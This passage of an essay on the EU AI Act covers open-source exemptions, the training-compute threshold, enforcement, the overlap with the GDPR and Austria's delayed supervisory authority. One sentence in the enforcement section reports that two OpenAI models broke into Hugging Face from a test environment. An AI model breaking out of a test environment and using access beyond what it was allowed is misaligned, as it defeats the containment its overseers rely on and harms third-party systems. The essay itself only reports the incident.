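The negotiators chose binding law in two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models got fairly light duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk got additional safety duties. The three governments did not get pure self-regulation, but providers could still use codes to show compliance. Even industry critics hesitated to reject the deal. The German AI Association still disliked the definition of AI, but it asked whether the Act's failure might cause greater collateral damage, including months of uncertainty for companies (KI Bundesverband, 2024).

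### What open-source providers are spared

The adopted law meets much of what the LAION letter asked for. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans, or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. A separate exemption covers general-purpose models:

| Duty of the provider | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
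|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Hochreiter is right about the last column, since an open licence does not release the provider of a model with systemic risk from any duty in the table. Forgó's slide on Article 53 omits this limit and mentions only the two copyright duties that remain. The limit exists because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it cannot recall them, and others can remove the safeguards.

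The exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model freely, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit commercial use or require companies with a very large number of users to get special permission. Meta's Llama licence has such a clause, so the exemption probably doesn't cover Llama, although Meta calls it open source.

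Exempting open-source developers from documentation shifts some of the work to their users. In the interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies that build high-risk systems said they had trouble getting the information they need to comply, particularly when they work with open-source models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's duties apply to AI researchers in many more cases than they realise, despite the exceptions for science and open source.

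### The training threshold

Whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, set in Article 51(2), is easy to estimate. For common language models, a rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

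The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The version with 405 billion parameters was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

Hochreiter has mocked a lower figure, telling Judex that lawmakers had defined general-purpose AI as something trained with 10^23 FLOP. The Act itself refers to "significant generality" and the ability to perform many different tasks. The figure comes from the July 2025 guidelines, where it is a sign that a model generating text, speech, images or video is general-purpose at all. NXAI trained xLSTM 7B on about 2.3 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, which is less exact for the model's unusual design, its training took about 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower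 figure and about a hundredth of the higher one.

The threshold thus favours Hochreiter's approach, which aims to get good results with far less computing power. This also makes it a weaker measure of danger, because an efficient model could be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The European Commission can therefore classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, exempt a larger one from the presumption if its provider shows that it is not among the most advanced, and change the threshold itself.

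Forgó follows the text of Article 51(2) with a slide that reads only "Lex Anti-OpenAI". He probably means that lawmakers set the threshold to catch OpenAI and spare companies like Mistral. If so, the strictest rules would burden the American leader rather than its European challengers, which is the opposite of Hochreiter's complaint.

The label was exaggerated but understandable in late 2023, because GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were the best-known models thought to be above the threshold. It soon became outdated. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, from several developers. The number can only have grown since then, and many of OpenAI's competitors now have models above it.

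### The code of practice and enforcement

In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice for general-purpose models, after a process with nearly 1,000 participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can sign the code and use it to show compliance, or they can choose other means. The copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to respect machine-readable opt-outs and not to bypass paywalls when collecting data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

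The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year after they began to apply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

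The first test had come in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

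Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026) by TIC's en la Web, so enforcement is not aimed at OpenAI alone. Some requests concern the safety of the most advanced models. Others concern copyright and transparency, and are directed especially at providers that stayed away from voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data. An open-source licence does not shield a provider from the copyright and transparency requests.

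## Overlap with the GDPR and enforcement in Austria

Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Those systems can also fall under older laws, such as the GDPR, that have their own authorities. Forgó's most practical complaint is that nobody has worked out how these laws apply together.

In the late 2022 podcast transcribed by the University of Vienna, Forgó named nine EU measures, some of them still drafts, including the AI Act, the GDPR, the Data Act, the Digital Services Act and the planned law on health data. He had a growing impression that in Europe the left hand does not know what the right is doing. He said that even people who study these texts for a living, as he does, find it very hard to relate them to each other. Each new law, he said, includes a clause making its provisions subject to the GDPR,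 which is quick to write but very hard to live by. He added that new legal text does not necessarily make the world better.

In the 2024 Rudolphina interview, Forgó asked which authority would be responsible if he fell victim to an AI or wanted to use one. He said this was unclear and that "remarkably little thought" had gone into it.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties untouched. The Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, told public bodies in 2024 that both laws therefore apply whenever an AI system processes personal data. This doesn't settle what to do when both regulate the same step.

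### Where the two laws meet

A developer who trains a hiring tool on old job applications needs a legal basis under the GDPR, in addition to any copyright permission. The AI Act does not supply that basis. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data and to document where it came from, but under Recital 63 the Act is not a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides otherwise.

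Developers can rarely ask every former applicant for consent, so they tend to rely on their "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted in December 2024 that developers of AI models can do this. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. There is still a tension between the two laws, because the AI Act requires representative data while the GDPR requires developers to use as little personal data as possible.

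The conflict is sharpest when a provider tests for bias. If a tool recommends 40% of applicants from one ethnic group for interview and 20% from another, the provider can detect the difference only by knowing which group each applicant belongs to. But Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete them afterwards. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so testing for bias in those areas is easier. An employer that wants to check a purchased tool on its own applicants cannot rely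 on Article 10(5), because it covers only providers. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 sought to extend the permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class.

Automated decisions are a third area of overlap. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws with suitable safeguards. The Datenschutzbehörde notes that the EU's Court of Justice tends to read the article broadly. The authority cites a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

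An Austrian case concerns the public employment service's software for estimating jobseekers' chances of finding work. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court ordered further investigation into whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied. If it did, the court could see nothing in the employment service's statute that would justify the processing.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR's because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the software's output. Under Article 86(3), however, it does not apply where other EU law already provides that right. Job applicants would therefore seek an explanation under the AI Act if a recruiter rejected them based on the software's output, and mainly under the GDPR if the software rejected them on its own, but they cannot tell from the outside which happened.

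The GDPR and the AI Act each require an impact assessment. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks to people's rights before it begins any high-risk processing of personal data. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment", but only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private firm that buys a hiring tool would usually need only the GDPR assessment. A public hospital would need both, although Article 27(4) lets it build the AI Act assessment on the GDPR one.

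Provisions like this one make the phrase "remarkably little thought" somewhat unfair. The drafters considered how the duties fit together on paper, but they left more questions open for the people and authorities who have to apply them.

### The Digital Omnibus

The law that amends the AI Act is now final. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bears the signature date of 8 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

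- **2 December 2026:** new prohibitions added by the Omnibus apply, and certain older systems that generate content lose their grace period for marking it as artificial.
- **2 August 2027:** each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply.

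One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. She objects to overregulation in general, a broader complaint than Forgó's, but her description also fits the overlap with the GDPR, because the regulation amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR.

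### A rejected applicant in Vienna

A hypothetical case, which is not Forgó's, illustrates his question about which authority is responsible. In December 2026 a private company in Vienna advertises for an accountant and receives 200 applications. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top twenty. A well-qualified woman with a Turkish surname comes 63rd and gets a standard rejection. She suspects that the software marked her down because of her origin.

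In *Wo bleibt die Umsetzung des AI Acts?*, the Green member of parliament Süleyman Zorba (2026) cites a 2025 study by the regulator RTR, which found that two-thirds of firms with more than 50 staff used AI in human resources. Preselecting and assessing applicants were among the main uses in recruitment.

| Route | Who handles it | Right applies from | What she could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR complaint | Datenschutzbehörde | 25 May 2018 | An order to the company, or a ban on the processing |
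| AI Act complaint (Article 85) | Market surveillance authority, which Austria has not named | 2 August 2026 | Possibly an investigation of the tool |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The employer | Probably 2 December 2027 | An account of the software's role in the decision |
| Discrimination claim | Equal Treatment Commission; labour court | 1 July 2004 | A non-binding opinion; compensation |

She would do best to start with the GDPR. She can ask the company for her data, and also ask whether it made an automated decision and how the software reached its result. The company normally has a month to answer. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on another case from Vienna, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied,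 and that providing a formula is not enough.

If the answer is poor, she has a year to complain to the Datenschutzbehörde. The company will probably argue that its recruiter made the decision, but nobody read her application, so the software arguably rejected her by itself. The company might then argue that automation was necessary. European guidelines that the Datenschutzbehörde recommends accept this argument for a job that attracts tens of thousands of applications, but this one attracted only 200. The company must also prove that it processed her data lawfully. If the authority finds a breach, it has to act and can forbid the processing, but she would have to sue in a civil court for damages.

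The complaint under the AI Act is weaker. RTR explains that national authorities can open an investigation based on a complaint, but the applicant has no right to a particular result. For now she could complain only about breaches of rules that already apply. If the software had judged her emotions in a video interview, for example, its use would probably have broken a ban in force since February 2025. The duties on data quality and human oversight, which matter more to her, do not start until December 2027. Even then, Article 111(2) generally exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied, unless their design changes significantly.

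The date from which Article 86 applies is open to interpretation. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed, so one could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules defining these systems apply only from 2 December 2027. A cautious lawyer would advise her not to rely on Article 86 before then.

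Anti-discrimination law applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Austria's Equal Treatment Act, a rejected job applicant has to present facts that make discrimination plausible. The employer then has to show that another reason was more likely. The Ombud for Equal Treatment can advise her, the Equal Treatment Commission can examine the case, and the labour and social court in Vienna can award compensation. The compensation is at least two months' pay if she would otherwise have got the job, but at most 500 euros if the employer proves that she would not have.

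Evidence is hard to get because a single rejection is little evidence of how a tool may disadvantage a whole group, and the company may not know how the tool works. She has six months from the rejection to go to court, but a dispute before the Datenschutzbehörde over access to her data can easily last longer. Applying to the Equal Treatment Commission suspends the deadline, so she would be wise to apply early.

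The market surveillance authority would have the best powers to examine the tool itself, and the Datenschutzbehörde cannot simply take its place. Article 74(8) gives data protection authorities, or equivalent bodies, a special role for certain high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections. These areas fall under points 1 and 6 to 8 of Annex III, while hiring falls under point 4. If she had been the target of a high-risk police system, the same office could have handled her case under both laws.

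### Austria's missing authority

The Austrian regulator RTR opened an AI Service Desk in early 2024 to inform companies and the public. The desk also supports the AI Advisory Board, of which Forgó is a member, but it cannot investigate anyone. In November 2024 the government started to name bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act. These bodies already protect fundamental rights under other laws and can request information about AI systems for that purpose.

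By the next deadline, 2 August 2025, each country had to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess products. Austria named neither. The AI consultant Alex Januschewsky (2026) writes in *KI-Strategie Österreich* that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, admitted the delay that summer and promised a solution before autumn. Januschewsky adds that the Datenschutzbehörde described Austria as "säumig", or in default, in its first newsletter of 2026.

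On 2 April 2026 Zorba and other members of parliament sent ministers fifteen questions about the delay. The answers came two months later. Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler (2026) responded to all fifteen in one sentence, saying that his ministry was not responsible for implementing the Act. Chancellor Christian Stocker (2026) replied that ministries were coordinating a draft law, including penalties, but gave no date. He could not give staffing or funding figures because budget talks were still going on.

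The members had also asked who was checking AI in lending and hiring in the meantime. Stocker answered that the AI Act, as a product-safety law, supplements existing supervision and does not replace it. He also said the high-risk duties were likely to be postponed. His reply is fair for those duties, since an authority would have had little to enforce. But the bans already applied, and the duties to label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) and identify chatbots were due to start on 2 August 2026.

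Shortly before that date, the opposition Greens (Grüne, 2026) objected that people would gain a right to complain but nobody would be there to receive their complaints. They blamed a year of quarrels over who should be responsible, and argued that the government could have built an authority on the RTR service desk. The Greens are not neutral, since they helped to set up the desk when they were in government, but events soon supported their main point. When the human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch (2026) tried to report unlabelled deepfakes in early October, the service desk told it that Austria had no complaints office.

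Patrick Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that on 23 September the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to let authorities issue written decisions using only rule-based software or AI. Until then, a human had to approve each one. Pröll gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Such a statute can provide the legal basis that the court could not find for the employment service's software, if the statute's safeguards satisfy Article 22.

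By late November 2026, Austria still had no authority. According to News.at, Pröll told the broadcaster Ö1 on 21 November that the coalition was in the final stages of negotiation and that he was confident there would be a complaints office by the end of the year. He said the office would have existed long ago if it had been up to him, but there had been different views about its basic structure.

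The answer to Forgó's question is still unclear in Austria, but the reason differs slightly from the one he gave. When he spoke in 2024, the Act had deliberately left the choice of authority to the member states, and they had more than a year to make it. The Austrian government is responsible for the gap since August 2025. Forgó had already said in the podcast that responsibility also lies at national level, and he criticised the Austrian habit of blaming Brussels for everything unpleasant and using everything pleasant in domestic politics.

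### Guidance and coordination

There is a good case that the overlap is manageable and partly intended. The applicant in Vienna has three grievances: what happened to her data, whether the product was sound, and whether the employer treated her equally. A single law would still have to address all three, and merging the existing laws could take away rights she has now. The Datenschutzbehörde treats parallel application of the GDPR and the AI Act as workable and has offered other authorities an informal exchange. The European Data Protection Board made guidelines on the relationship between the two laws a high priority in its strategy for 2024 to 2027.

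Courts can also help. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice allowed the authority to examine whether Meta had complied with the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and respect their earlier decisions. Similar cooperation would be possible under the AI Act.

Germany also argued for a long time, but in the summer of 2026 it named its Federal Network Agency as the central market surveillance authority. *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a post on the consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more for companies using AI. If that is right, Austria's enforcement gap is less serious for everyday uses than it looks, because its data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, is already operating. The gap remains serious for deepfakes of invented people, or for a faulty tool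 that handles personal data lawfully.

Guidance can help an employer combine two assessments, but the employer still needs to know how the tool works. In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, Hacker found that even the companies that build high-risk systems struggle to get such information. A company that only buys one is unlikely to find it easier.

The Austrian coalition is arguing about a similar organisational problem. Pröll wants to avoid duplication and "hundreds of authorities" that dispute who is responsible. His coalition partner NEOS wants a modern digital authority as a one-stop shop. Such an authority could not take over everything, since the GDPR requires independent data protection supervision and only a court can award the applicant compensation. But it could accept her complaint and forward each part to the right place, so she would not have to work out who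 is responsible for what.
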